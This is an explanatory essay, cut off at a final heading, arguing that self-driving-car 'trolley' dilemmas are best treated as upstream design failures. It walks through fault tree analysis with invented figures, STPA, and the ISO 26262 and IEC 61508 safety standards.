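# Why safety engineering treats dilemmas as design failures

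## What the claim says and the terms it needs

Safety engineering is the discipline that keeps the risk from technical systems, such as lifts, reactors, aircraft and cars, at an acceptable level. Safety engineers do most of their work before anything has gone wrong, looking for ways a system could hurt someone and changing the design so that this happens less often or does less damage. When philosophers and journalists began to ask whom a self-driving car should hit if it must hit somebody, many engineers replied that the question comes too late. They argued that a machine usually has only harmful options left because of an earlier bad decision, and that the useful work is to find that decision.

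In a hypothetical case, a self-driving car is travelling down a city street at 50 km/h when a pedestrian steps into its lane from behind a parked van 15 m ahead. A cyclist is in the only path around the pedestrian. The car will cover the 15 m in just over a second and cannot stop in that distance, so whatever it does now, it will probably injure someone.

Suppose a self-driving car passes a parked van too fast to stop for the people hidden behind it, and it will hit someone whichever way it steers. Someone who asks whom the car should hit takes the speed, the van and the line of sight as given and varies only the steering. We can also ask why the car was going too fast to stop, which treats all of these as results of people's choices, because a programmer wrote the speed rule, a company released the car onto this street, and a city allowed parking there. The car faces a forced choice, or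 dilemma, meaning that every option still open to the system causes serious harm or breaks a serious duty. The decisions that led to the dilemma are upstream, meaning earlier in the chain of causes, anywhere from a few seconds before the event back to design, testing and management.

Answering one of the two questions does not answer the other. Knowing that a car should have been doing 30 km/h does not settle what it should do when it is already doing 50. Anyone who puts the upstream question first therefore has to justify that priority.

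### From trams to self-driving cars

The question of whom to hit comes from moral philosophy. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track to another, with five men working on one track and one man on the other. Most people think he should steer towards the one. She compared him with a judge who can save five hostages from a mob only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Most people are appalled at that idea, although it also trades one life for five. Foot argued that the driver will breach a duty not to injure whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can, whereas the judge would injure one person to aid others, and the duty to aid is weaker. Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, challenged this explanation by giving the decision to a bystander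 at a switch. The bystander injures nobody by doing nothing, so on Foot's account he should leave the switch alone. Thomson thought he may throw it anyway, while a surgeon may not cut up a healthy visitor to supply five patients with organs. She called the difficulty of explaining this difference the trolley problem.

Both stories begin after something has gone wrong. Thomson's driver steps on the brakes and they do not work, but the story doesn't explain why nobody had noticed their condition. Foot openly acknowledged that such examples are contrived. In another of hers, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave with a party of explorers trapped behind him. She remarks that the right thing to do is obviously to sit down and wait until he grows thin, but "philosophers have arranged" for the water to be rising. She also conceded that in real life the death of the man on the track would hardly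 ever be certain. These simplifications suit a thought experiment for comparing moral principles, since the comparison would fail if a harmless option remained. They become a problem when someone treats the thought experiment as a description of real traffic.

That reading came with the first driverless cars. Rough Type's *Moral code* retells the sort of scenario the psychologist Gary Marcus had in mind, in which a Google car is crossing a bridge at 50 miles an hour when a scuffle pushes three schoolchildren into its path, and it must either run them over or swerve off the bridge. Academic work soon followed. In *Enter Technico*, a reply from an engineer's perspective to a recent book on regulating such dilemmas, Hölzer (2025) cites a literature review that dates the first research paper to 2014. (He also points out that Thomson herself later gave up her judgement about the bystander.) By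 2016 the analogy was familiar enough for Nyholm and Smids (2016) to criticise it in *The Ethics of Accident-Algorithms for Self-Driving Cars*. They noted, among other differences, that programmers decide in advance and at leisure, without knowing for certain what any manoeuvre will bring about.

Davnall (2019), in *Solving the Single-Vehicle Self-Driving Car Trolley Problem*, collected several of these scenarios. In one, by Patrick Lin, the car must strike either an eight-year-old girl or an eighty-year-old grandmother. In another, by Fiona Woollard, a tree falls into the road, with a lone pedestrian on one pavement and a crowd of schoolchildren on the other. Davnall observed that the collisions are "inevitable" only in the sense that the obstacles lie within the car's stopping distance. That distance depends on speed, which the car controls. Still, slowing down cannot prevent every such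 dilemma, because a car slow enough to stop for any falling tree would hardly move.

### The engineers' answer

Andrew Chatham, an engineer at X, Alphabet's research division, gave the best-known version of the reply in 2016. Techdirt's *Engineers Say If Automated Cars Experience 'The Trolley Problem'* reports him saying that the project's cars had never had to pick between "the baby stroller or the grandmother", and that if one ever did, "usually that would mean you made a mistake a couple of seconds earlier." He recommended slamming on the brakes in any remaining cases because, he said, the car has the most certain information about what is directly in front of it and controls braking more precisely than swerving. Techdirt was sympathetic but thought some car would probably face such a choice eventually, which Chatham's "usually" allows for.

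In the roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues, 2021), Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, explained the point using driving lessons. A learner who turns into a narrow street, where a sudden obstacle might be unavoidable, slows down just in case. Kuipers argued that driving skill means recognising the "upstream decision points" at which a driver can still avoid the dilemma, and that a self-driving car's developer is responsible for giving it that knowledge. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, agreed and called it a classic exercise in defensive driving. The parked-van case closely resembles Kuipers' narrow street, except that it leaves out the slowing down.

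An official body had by then written the same idea into a set of rules. The Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017), which the German transport minister had appointed, laid down in rule 5 that designers must build the technology so that critical situations, dilemmas included, "do not arise in the first place". It wanted them to use the whole range of technical means and listed some:

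- limiting the use of the system to traffic environments that it can control;
- the vehicle's sensors and its braking performance;
- signals for people at risk;
- "intelligent" road infrastructure that prevents hazards.

The same rule calls for programming the car to drive defensively and anticipate hazards, with as little risk as possible to vulnerable road users. The commission looked further back than the couple of seconds Chatham had considered, to the road layout and the decision about where the car may operate at all. It also wrote rules for harm that proves unavoidable, and said outright that present technology will not prevent every accident in mixed traffic.

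Speakers differ considerably in how strong they mean the answer to be. Trent Victor, who led crash-avoidance work at Volvo, made the strongest claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Self-driving cars to affect UK motor insurance industry, warns Volvo chief*. He said that self-driving cars would never get into such situations, because they would assess a conflict well in advance and slow down or change lanes. A single counterexample would refute that. Johansson and Nilsson (2016), in *Disarming the Trolley Problem*, require only that the design make the probability of a trolley situation acceptably low, as with any other danger in a safety-critical product. Their car would estimate its own ability to handle surprises and adapt its driving to the estimate, so it would slow down beside the van if its ability to cope there were uncertain. This position is easier to defend, but unlike Victor's, it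 requires someone to decide what probability is acceptable and show that the car achieves it.

### Rarity, prevention and testing

People who give the engineering answer often treat three claims as one. The *rarity claim* is that forced choices are rare. The *prevention claim* is that earlier design decisions could have prevented most of those that do occur. The *testing claim* is that testing should therefore focus on those earlier decisions. Any of these could be true while another is false, so each needs its own evidence.

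The World Economic Forum (2018) argues that real trolley cases are rare because they require several conditions to coincide. A human driver must see the collision coming in time to consider alternatives, must have only one alternative, which would also kill someone, and must still react fast enough to take it. The Forum judges this combination extremely unlikely and notes that such crashes never appear in the news or in court decisions, even though about 40,200 people died on American roads in 2016. The argument has some force for human drivers but less for automated ones, because two of the three conditions concern the slowness of human perception and reaction, which automation should improve. The lack of news reports is also weak evidence, because crash reports record what the car hit but seldom what else it could have done. Supporting the rarity claim would require a count of these situations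 and the number of miles or trips over which they were counted.

To settle the prevention claim, the evidence has to show, for particular forced choices, that some feasible earlier change would have removed them. Counting forced choices is not enough, because they might be rare but beyond anyone's control, or common but easy to design out. Readers commenting on Techdirt's article disagreed about whether a driver could avoid such a choice. One of them, a former teacher of defensive driving, described a driver who runs into thick fog and must either slow down and risk a collision from behind or keep going blind. He wrote that the right answer is to leave the freeway beforehand or set out before the fog forms. Another replied that he had once met fog on an unfamiliar two-lane road between hedges, with nowhere to pull off for about five miles and faster cars coming up behind him. Both may be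 right. A driver can avoid fog he has reason to expect, so the prevention claim depends on how much of the danger is foreseeable, and to whom.

The words "to whom" matter because preventing a dilemma sometimes means changing something other than the car. Science Focus' *Could your self-driving car choose to kill you?* describes a car climbing round a bend on a narrow mountain road while two children cycle down towards it on the wrong side and a truck approaches in the other lane. Even if the car stops, the children will ride into it. A slower car would help somewhat, but much of the remedy, such as a wider road or a separate cycle path, is up to the road authority. An advocate of the prevention claim can count such a case as preventable, but that doesn't excuse the car's designers from planning for it.

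The testing claim is a recommendation, and it does not follow from the other two claims alone. It also assumes that tests of earlier decisions find more danger for the same effort, and that tests of last-second choices reveal little else worth knowing. NC State's *Ditching the Trolley Problem* (2023) gives a partial argument for it. In it, Dario Cecchini and Veljko Dubljević, who study moral judgement in traffic, say that drivers face far more realistic moral decisions every day, such as whether to exceed the speed limit or run a red light, and that these matter because they can lead to life-or-death situations. This is a reason to test ordinary driving, but not yet a reason to stop testing extraordinary driving. The same gap appears when evaluators put an AI model in a contrived situation with no acceptable way out and critics object that the situation would never arise.

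### Hazard, fault, failure and risk

Engineers use a few terms to separate the stages leading to an accident, which ordinary speech tends to blur. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm in some surroundings. In the parked-van case, the hazard is a car moving too fast to stop within the visible stretch of road. It exists before the pedestrian appears, and also on days when no pedestrian appears.

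A *fault* is a defect in a part, a program or a specification. A *failure* is the loss of a required function, which may follow from a fault. Thomson's trolley suffers a failure because its brakes no longer slow it, presumably due to a fault in the brakes. The car beside the van may have suffered no failure, with its sensors, brakes and software all working as specified. If there is a fault, it is in a specification that permits 50 km/h past a hidden space. This distinction affects what counts as a hazard. ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for functional safety (safety from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems), defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by malfunctioning behaviour, as reproduced in the glossary *ISO 26262 용어*. A note to the definition gives the more general meaning as a potential source of harm. Under the narrower definition, a car that obeys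 a bad speed rule presents no hazard.

*Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity. Suppose a fleet of cars passes parked vans *n* times a year, that in a fraction *p* of those passings someone steps out too close for the car to stop, and that each such encounter causes an average harm of *s*. The yearly risk from this source is then

*n* × *p* × *s*.

A rule about whom to hit can change only *s*. A lower speed reduces *p*, because fewer people will step out within the shorter stopping distance, and it also reduces *s*, because the car hits with less force. Keeping the cars off such streets reduces *n*. A claim that forced choices are "rare" also needs to specify whether it means per passing or per year. If a fleet made ten million passings a year and *p* were one in a million (both figures are invented), a forced choice would be very unlikely for any one passenger, but the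 fleet would still meet about ten a year.

*Residual risk* is the risk that remains after all protective measures. The German commission accepted that some would remain and held that it need not bar automated driving so long as the overall balance of risks is positive compared with human drivers. Residual risk includes forced choices that nobody could reasonably have designed away, and anyone who classifies them this way concedes that they exist.

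The *operational design domain*, or ODD, is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which designers intend a system to work. Hölzer uses the term "ODD fallacy" for the assumption that a car that drives itself well in one environment will do so in others. Millions of miles without a dilemma, such as Chatham could cite, are therefore evidence that dilemmas are rare on the roads where the cars drove, but dilemmas may be more common on a street lined with delivery vans.

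### Remove, guard, warn

Safety engineers also prefer removing a hazard to guarding against it, and guarding against it to warning people about it. The American military standard for system safety, MIL-STD-882, gives the highest priority to eliminating hazards through design choices. Removal is best because a hazard that no longer exists needs nobody's attention. A guard has to work when it is needed, so engineers like guards that a breakdown itself sets off. In a lift, for example, the cable holds spring-loaded brakes open, and if the cable breaks, the brakes grip the rails. A warning works only if someone notices it, understands it and has time to act.

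For the car and the van, removing the hazard means driving slowly enough to stop within the stretch of road the car can see is clear, or having no parking on the street. Automatic emergency braking and a front end that yields on impact are guards. Sounding the horn is a warning, which does little with only a second left. The measures in German rule 5 cover all three ranks: limits on where the car may drive, sensors and brakes, and signals for people at risk. A rule for choosing between the pedestrian and the cyclist falls outside the ranking. It applies only after every ranked measure has failed or was never taken, and it can at best limit the damage.

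Removing a hazard can also make a system less useful, and the ranking does not specify how much usefulness to give up. In the interviews reported in *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), one expert suggested that automated vehicles should limit their speed in pedestrian zones, while others discussed the need to balance safety with efficiency. Every city street has places where a person could step out unseen, though on nearly every occasion nobody will. Long before a pedestrian steps out, someone has to decide how slowly cars should pass these places, and that decision affects other people's safety.

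## Tracing a forced choice back to its causes with fault trees

The programmer, the company and the city could each have prevented the forced choice beside the parked van. Fault tree analysis is the classic way for an engineer to compare how much the changes open to them would have helped. The analyst starts from a single unwanted event and draws its possible causes as a branching diagram, the fault tree.

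Ericson (1999) credits fault tree analysis to H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who developed it around 1961 to examine the launch controls of the American Minuteman nuclear missile. Nobody could estimate the chance of an accidental launch by counting accidental launches, so the estimate had to come from the chances of smaller faults. Boeing then extended the work to the whole weapon system. The *WS-133B Fault Tree Analysis Program Plan*, written in 1963, sets three aims, all concerned with what happens before a launch: to find the probabilities of inadvertent and faulty launches, to identify the failures that contribute too much to them, and to recommend corrections.

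According to Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002), in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications*, NASA avoided quantitative risk analysis until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, because an early calculation for the Apollo project had given an unacceptably low probability of getting astronauts to the Moon and back. The nuclear industry took up the method sooner, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and its American regulator issued the *Fault Tree Handbook* by Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues (1981). American aviation and nuclear regulators now require fault trees, as does ISO 26262, according to Nicoletti, Lopuhaa and colleagues (2023) in *PFL*.

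### From the unwanted event to its causes

Stamatelatos and colleagues divide fault tree analysis into eight steps. In the first five, the analyst defines the objective, the unwanted event (called the *top event*), the scope, the level of detail and ground rules, such as how to name things. The analyst then builds the tree, evaluates it, and explains the results to decision-makers. The choice of top event determines what goes in the rest of the tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that analysts get it wrong surprisingly often because they do not check it with the person who asked for the analysis.

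The analyst builds the tree by working backwards in the smallest possible steps. If no water comes out of a tap, either the tap is blocked or no water is reaching it. The analyst looks at the pipe behind the tap only if no water is reaching it. Jumping straight to one suspected cause, such as the water company cutting off the supply, risks missing the others. The analyst stops at *basic events*, which need no further breakdown because there are data for them or because more detail would not affect the decision.

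Gates connect the events. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the lower ones happen. Under an OR gate, any one of them is enough. If the lower events are independent, meaning that one does not make another more or less likely, the probabilities are

Pr(A and B) = Pr(A) × Pr(B)

Pr(A or B) = Pr(A) + Pr(B) − Pr(A) × Pr(B).

The subtraction keeps the analyst from double-counting cases in which both causes occur. It hardly matters for rare events. If two causes each have a probability of 0.01, leaving it out gives 0.02 instead of 0.0199.

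A *minimal cut set* is a set of basic events that together are enough to cause the top event, but are not enough if any one of them is removed. The analyst multiplies the probabilities of the events in each cut set to get that set's probability, then adds the results to approximate the probability of the top event. Stamatelatos and colleagues consider this approximation accurate to within about 10% as long as the basic events have probabilities below 0.1.

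### The parked van as a fault tree

For the car and the van, the top event is "no harmless option left". It occurs only if someone steps out too close, the car has no free path around them, and it cannot stop in time. The numbers below are invented and apply to a car passing one parked van once.

- No harmless option left (AND)
  - Someone steps out closer than a car doing 50 km/h can stop: P = 0.0001
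  - The car has no free path around them: L = 0.3
  - The car cannot stop in time (OR)
    - It has not slowed down near the van: S = 0.05
    - It detects the person late: D = 0.01
    - Its brakes are weak: B = 0.0001

The distance in P is that of a car at 50 km/h, whatever the car's actual speed. Otherwise slowing down would change both P and S, and we could not simply multiply them.

The OR gate gives 1 − (1 − S)(1 − D)(1 − B), which is about 0.06. Multiplying by P and L gives about 1.8 forced choices per million vans passed. The fleet imagined earlier, with ten million passings a year, would meet about 18 a year. The tree has three minimal cut sets:

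- {P, L, S}, at 1.5 per million;
- {P, L, D}, at 0.3 per million;
- {P, L, B}, at 0.003 per million.

Analysts look first for cut sets with a single member, because that one event is enough to cause the top event. This tree has none, since every route to the forced choice requires a person, a blocked path and something that keeps the car from stopping.

Suppose the company improves the software so that the car fails to slow down on only one passing in a thousand, reducing S to 0.001. The total falls to about 0.33 per million, or roughly three a year for the fleet. With the original software, perfect brakes would leave the total at 1.8 per million. So would a better rule for choosing between the pedestrian and the cyclist, since the rule applies only after the top event has happened. Reducing the number of such choices requires changing the events that lead to them.

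An advocate of choice rules could fairly object that this is true by definition. If the top event were "the car does more harm than it had to", the AND gate would need "the car picks the worse option" as another input, and a perfect rule would bring the total to zero. So the tree cannot show that choice rules are worthless. Engineers study what follows an event with a different diagram, an *event tree*, which runs forwards through the possible outcomes, and a rule about whom to hit belongs there.

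In the fault tree, reducing S cuts the frequency of forced choices by about four fifths. To do as much good, a choice rule would have to cut the average harm per forced choice by the same proportion, which seems unlikely when the options are hitting a pedestrian and hitting a cyclist at much the same speed.

Fault trees do not include the burden of each remedy, so the claim that the earlier remedies are also the less burdensome ones needs a separate calculation. Driving 50 m at 30 km/h instead of 50 km/h takes about 2.4 seconds longer. Reducing S from 0.05 to 0.001 means slowing down on 49 more passings in every thousand. At the invented rates, preventing one forced choice adds about 22 hours of travel time, spread over some 34,000 passings. Most people would probably consider that a small burden. If pedestrians stepped out a hundred times less often, preventing one forced choice would add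 about 2,200 hours, and the case for slowing down would be less obvious.

### Which cause matters most

Analysts rank causes with *importance measures*. *Fussell-Vesely importance* is the share of the forced choice's total probability that comes from cut sets containing a given event. *Risk reduction worth* is how far that total would fall if the event never happened, and *risk achievement worth* is how far it would rise if the event were certain. The *Birnbaum measure* is the difference between the total with the event certain and the total with it impossible.

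| Cause | Share of total | Forced choices per million passings if it never happened | Forced choices per million passings if it always happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone steps out too close | 100% | 0 | 17,900 |
| No free path | 100% | 0 | 6.0 |
| Car has not slowed down | 83% | 0.30 | 30 |
| Late detection | 17% | 1.5 | 30 |
| Weak brakes | 0.2% | 1.8 | 30 |

Weak brakes contribute almost nothing to the total, yet a car with them faces about 17 times as many forced choices as the average car. A designer would therefore achieve little by improving the brakes, but it is still worthwhile for an owner to check the existing ones. The two causes with the highest shares in the table are only partly under the car's control. Removing the parking space, which only the city can do, would help more than any change to the software.

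A ranking of causes can withstand quite large errors in the data if the gaps between the causes are wide enough. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that in many past analyses fewer than a fifth of the basic events accounted for more than 90% of the total, and that importances often differed by factors of ten or more. If people step out ten times as often as assumed, there will be ten times as many forced choices, but failing to slow down will still account for 83% of them. The ranking of failing to slow down above late detection is less certain, because late detection would be the bigger problem in a fleet that already slows down properly on 99.5% of passings.

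Analysts can also carry the uncertainty through the calculation. An established method is to give each basic event a range of probabilities, draw values at random, and recompute the tree thousands of times. *Fuzzy Fault Trees Formalized* (2024) assumes that exact failure rates are infeasible to obtain in practice. The related method in *Fuzzy Fault Trees* (2025) gives each basic event a fuzzy number, which is a range of values that are possible to different degrees, and produces one for the top event. These methods show uncertainty that a single figure omits, but only uncertainty about causes already in the tree.

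### Shared causes and missing ones

Multiplying probabilities at an AND gate assumes that the failures are independent, and fault trees can go badly wrong when they aren't. A *common-cause failure* happens when one cause disables several parts at about the same time. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three redundant components, each with a one in a thousand chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail together is one in a billion. But if just 1% of failures come from a shared cause, such as a manufacturing defect that inspectors missed, the chance rises 10,000-fold to one in 100,000. The shared causes they list include check valves that someone installed backwards and nobody tested afterwards.

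The same problem could undermine the improvement to the car. Suppose the designers try to reduce S from 0.05 to 0.001 by adding a second system for recognising parked vans. To reach that target, the second system can miss no more than one in 50 of the vans that the first system misses. A system that misses one in 50 of all vans would be good enough if the two failed independently, but the vans that the first system misses will be the difficult ones, such as dark vans against a low sun. If both systems use the same camera, a dirty lens will make both fail.

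Street conditions can also make events in the tree dependent. For example, pedestrians and cyclists are both more common outside a school at four in the afternoon. If the path is blocked 60% of the time when someone steps out, instead of 30%, the total doubles to 3.6 per million. An analyst can account for this by using the 60% figure in the tree, but has to notice the connection first.

A fault tree also does not contain every cause. Stamatelatos and colleagues say that it covers only the faults the analyst considers realistic. The tree above assumes that a car which has slowed down, sees well and has good brakes can always stop, but a child may run out two metres in front of it. If this happens once in a million passings, and the path is blocked in 30% of those cases, it adds about 0.3 per million. This would be easy to overlook when the total was 1.8, but it nearly doubles the improved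 total of 0.33, and making the car slow down more reliably will not reduce it. As designers remove the causes they know about, the ones they left out make up a growing part of what remains. Hindsight helps an analyst find these causes after an actual accident, but a designer has to look for them without it.

### Accidents in which no part fails

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a more basic objection in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (Leveson, 2026). She argues that fault trees and similar tools assume accidents come from failing components, and that this assumption is no longer enough for systems full of software. A brake part wears out, so an engineer can measure its failure rate λ and calculate the probability of failure within a time *t* as 1 − e^(−λ*t*). Software does not wear out, but it can be unsafe while doing exactly what its developers told it to do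 if they did not foresee the situation it is in.

Leveson's colleague John Thomas (2018) cites the 1993 crash of a Lufthansa Airbus A320 at Warsaw. The software checked for two signs that the aircraft was on the ground: at least 6.3 tons on each main landing gear leg, and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. The aircraft landed one side first in a crosswind, and its wheels slid on the wet runway. The thrust reversers, which help to slow an aircraft after touchdown, stayed locked for nine seconds. Two people died, although the software had worked as designed. Airbus later lowered the weight threshold to 2 tons.

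A safety device can also contribute to an accident. In Leveson's account of the 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk chemical plant in the Netherlands, an automatic system closed off the flare, where the plant burns waste gas, to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped gas in the reactor, and the pressure rose until the reactor burst.

Leveson's alternative, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), treats safety as a control problem. It has four steps: analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them, diagram who or what controls what, identify unsafe control actions, and work out scenarios in which each of these actions could occur. A controller can be a person, a program or an organization's management. Each controller acts on a picture of the situation, called its *process model*, which it updates from feedback, and many accidents begin when this model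 is wrong.

In the *STPA Handbook* by Leveson and Thomas (2018), an unsafe control action is one that leads to a hazard in a particular context and under worst-case conditions. The description has five parts: the controller, the type of error, the action, the context and the hazard. For the parked van, one would read:

The speed controller does not command the car to slow down as it approaches a parked van that hides the kerb, so the car is going too fast to stop within the visible stretch of road.

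Leveson and Thomas recognise four types of error. A controller can leave out a command, or give an unsafe one, such as braking hard with a lorry close behind. It can also give a command at the wrong time, or stop too soon or continue too long, as when the car speeds up again before it has passed the van.

The analysts then ask why the speed controller might not slow the car. The detector may correctly report no pedestrian because none is visible, and the speed controller may then treat the lane as clear because its designers equated "no one detected" with "no one there". Both parts meet their specifications. The remedy is a new requirement that the speed controller treat a hidden space as one that may contain a person. A fault tree could also include this cause, but its box for "has not slowed down" does not prompt analysts to look for it.

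Defenders of fault trees can point out that a basic event need not be a broken part. Stamatelatos and colleagues allow human errors, software errors and other relevant events, and in the van tree the most important cause within the car's control is a bad driving decision. They also model common causes explicitly, which partly answers a presentation from AVIATE (2024), at the University of Illinois, that lists the need for independent failures among the limits of probabilistic risk assessment. The Warsaw accident could have appeared in a tree as "one leg carries less than 6.3 tons", but the real strength of Leveson's objection is that analysts might not have thought to include it.

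STPA depends on the analyst's imagination as well. In *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023) applied it to a driverless car that comes too close to pedestrians. They listed two dangerous behaviours, failing to brake to a standstill and leaving the lane towards someone nearby, and derived 14 unsafe control actions from them. They stress that STPA does little to identify hazards. Analysts have to supply these at the start, and if they forget a dangerous behaviour, they also miss the control actions behind it. Graubohm and colleagues consider the aim of STPA similar to that of fault tree analysis, which is to find the causes of hazards already identified.

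Leveson and Thomas wrote in 2018 that in every evaluation STPA found all the causal scenarios that the older methods found, and many others, for less time and money. They had developed and promoted STPA, and there is less evidence for it than their claim suggests. *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis* (Thomas, 2012) acknowledged that STPA still had no formal structure and that people applied it ad hoc. In 2026 Leveson wrote that there were very few scientific comparisons with HAZOP, a method that looks for deviations from normal operation, and that the published ones had methodological weaknesses. The best comparison she knew of concerned a fertiliser plant, where the HAZOP team produced 436 recommended actions but missed a valve requirement that contributed to a later hydrogen fire. This is a good reason not to rely on HAZOP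 alone, but the comparison covered only one plant and did not test fault trees.

STPA also produces no probabilities. In Leveson's approach, risk depends on how well the controls enforce safety. An engineer can use STPA to discover that the speed controller doesn't account for hidden spaces, but not to show that forced choices are rare or that slowing down prevents more of them than better detection would. Those claims need probabilities, and a fault tree is one way to combine them. An engineer could reasonably use STPA to find causes and then put them into a fault tree.

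### Fault trees for learned components

The number for late detection is the hardest to supply in the van tree, because a self-driving car recognises people with a neural network that has learned from examples. Nobody wrote the rules it follows, and it has no λ that an engineer could look up. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (Pai, 2025) shows how to deal with such a component in a warning system for aircraft on the ground. A neural network looks for "No Entry" signs in camera images, and the system alerts the crew if the aircraft is approaching a prohibited area.

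Pai begins with the harm and works down to the network. Losing the alert has only minor consequences because the pilots should be watching for signs themselves, so the safety assessment allows it up to once in a thousand flight hours. An earlier fault tree for the same system allowed missed signs in 4 of 10,000 flights. The effective limit for the learned component is half that, after adjusting for two signs and four hours in an average flight. The system examines 12 images and confirms a sign only if the network has detected it in enough of them. Pai uses the limit to derive how many detections to require and how often the network may miss a sign in a single image. The tree thus includes poor performance by the network, with a probability that developers can test against.

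However, "probability" means something different for a trained network, which always gives the same answer to the same image. The randomness comes from the images it receives. Pai defines the probability of failure as the share of inputs that the network gets wrong, weighted by how often each input occurs. This figure changes when the car moves to a different city, even though the car is the same. Errors may also come in clusters, because 12 images of one sign taken within a few seconds look much alike. Treating them as 12 independent chances to recognize the sign would repeat the mistake made with the three redundant components.

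Other researchers are changing the trees themselves. *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties* (2023) criticises ordinary gates for making the link between cause and effect certain, when glare, for example, only sometimes delays detection. A Bayesian network can instead attach a probability to each link, and *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (2025) uses such networks for safety analysis. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes a method that extends fault trees and event trees to automated cars that work as built but are not good enough for the situation.

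The fault tree for the parked van should use the rate at which the network is late in detecting people who step out from behind vans on the streets where the car drives. The network's average rate over all pedestrians could be far too low. Suppose D is 0.01 by day but 0.2 at dusk, when people in dark clothes are hard to see. With everything else unchanged, the car would meet about 7.2 forced choices per million passings at dusk, and late detection would replace failure to slow down as the main cause.

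## What functional safety standards and SOTIF count as a defect

Late detection at dusk may cause most of the forced choices beside the parked van, but that alone does not make it a defect. No camera works as well in the dark as by day, and a manufacturer could reply that the car works as designed. Whether anyone has to fix the late detection depends on the car industry's safety standards. ISO 26262 covers parts and programs that malfunction, while the newer ISO 21448 covers cars that are dangerous even when they do what their designers intended.

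### Functional safety

IEC 61508 is the parent standard for functional safety. The International Electrotechnical Commission first published its seven parts between 1998 and 2000 and revised them in 2010. It applies to every industry, although railways, refineries and nuclear plants have their own versions. Its basic idea is that a safety system must either work correctly or fail predictably and safely, like lift brakes that grip when the cable breaks. Another premise is that no risk can be reduced to zero.

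IEC 61508 distinguishes failures by their cause. *Random hardware failures* come from wear and ageing, as when a soldered joint cracks. Engineers can't predict when a particular joint will crack, but they can measure how often such joints do. *Systematic failures* come from mistakes in a specification, a design, a program or a manufacturing process. Every copy of the product contains the mistake and fails under the conditions that trigger it. A spare computer protects against a cracked joint, but not against a programming mistake if both computers run the same program.

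The standard sets numerical limits for random failures. It sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels, and a function that runs continuously at level 3 must average less than one dangerous failure in ten million hours, or about 1,140 years. This limit is less strict than it looks, because a million devices that each run for an hour a day could still produce about 36 dangerous failures a year.

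A limit of this kind is little use against mistakes, because nobody knows the rate of undiscovered mistakes. IEC 61508 addresses them through the *safety life cycle*, a sequence of 16 phases with methods and checks for each. The first five phases cover analysis, the next eight cover design and construction, and the last three cover operation through decommissioning. The sequence starts with analysis because an error there can undermine all the later work.

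ISO 26262 adapted this approach to road vehicles in 2011, at first only for passenger cars of up to 3,500 kg. The 2018 edition added requirements for trucks, buses and trailers. Engineers define the system, look for its hazards, set safety goals, and derive hardware and software requirements from those goals. They then test what they have built against the requirements. *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment Framework for Automated Vehicles* (Ploeg, de Gelder and colleagues, 2021) describes the last step as checking on the whole vehicle that the safety goals were both met and sufficient. The check for sufficiency matters because a car can pass every test of a goal that was set too low.

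### From three ratings to a safety goal

ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018) puts hazard analysis and risk assessment in the concept phase, before anyone has designed much. A team lists the ways in which the system could malfunction, combines each with a driving situation, and gives the combination three ratings:

- *severity*, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries);
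- *exposure*, from E0 (incredibly unlikely) to E4 (high probability), for how often the car is in that situation, whether or not anything malfunctions;
- *controllability*, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control), for whether the driver could still prevent the injury.

If any rating is zero, the hazard needs no integrity level. Otherwise the ratings determine an *automotive safety integrity level*, or ASIL, from A (the least strict) to D. Engineers look the level up in a table, but the table follows a simple sum:

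| S + E + C | Level |
|---|---|
| 10 | D |
| 9 | C |
| 8 | B |
| 7 | A |
| 6 or less | none; ordinary quality management is enough |

Half of the 36 combinations without a zero need no integrity level, and only one, S3 with E4 and C3, requires level D.

A car is travelling through town at 50 km/h when an electronic fault disables the brakes on all four wheels, and people are crossing the road ahead. A pedestrian hit at that speed could easily die, so the severity is S3. Most cars spend much of their time in traffic with people nearby, so the exposure is E4. The driver can still steer, sound the horn or pull the parking brake, but few drivers could do any of this effectively in a second or two, so the controllability is C3. The ratings add up to 10, which gives level D. If the fault disabled only the rear brakes, most drivers could still stop with the front ones, so the controllability would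 be C2 and the level C.

The team assumes that the brakes have failed and rates how bad that would be, regardless of how likely the failure is. The resulting level determines how much work the designers must do to make the failure improbable. Brakes rarely fail because engineers have worked so hard on them, so the rarity of failures doesn't justify a lower level.

The analysis produces a safety goal, such as "the car must not lose its braking while it is moving", with level D attached. Engineers break the goal down into requirements for components such as the pedal sensor and the control unit. They may meet a high level with two redundant parts that each satisfy a lower one, provided the parts are independent, the same assumption that causes trouble in fault trees.

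A safety goal describes a state the car must avoid, and it does not rank victims. A fatal injury is rated S3 on the severity scale whether the victim is a child, a grandmother or the driver. Engineers use the scale's ranking of injuries to divide up their effort years before anyone is in danger, and the car does not use it to choose whom to hit.

The ratings leave room for judgement, and two companies can rate the same hazard differently. Controllability is the most awkward of the three to apply to a self-driving car. In an ordinary car, the driver's ability to avoid harm can keep a hazard out of the top level. With nobody at the wheel, the team can rarely justify a rating better than C3 unless other road users could get out of the way.

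### When nothing is broken

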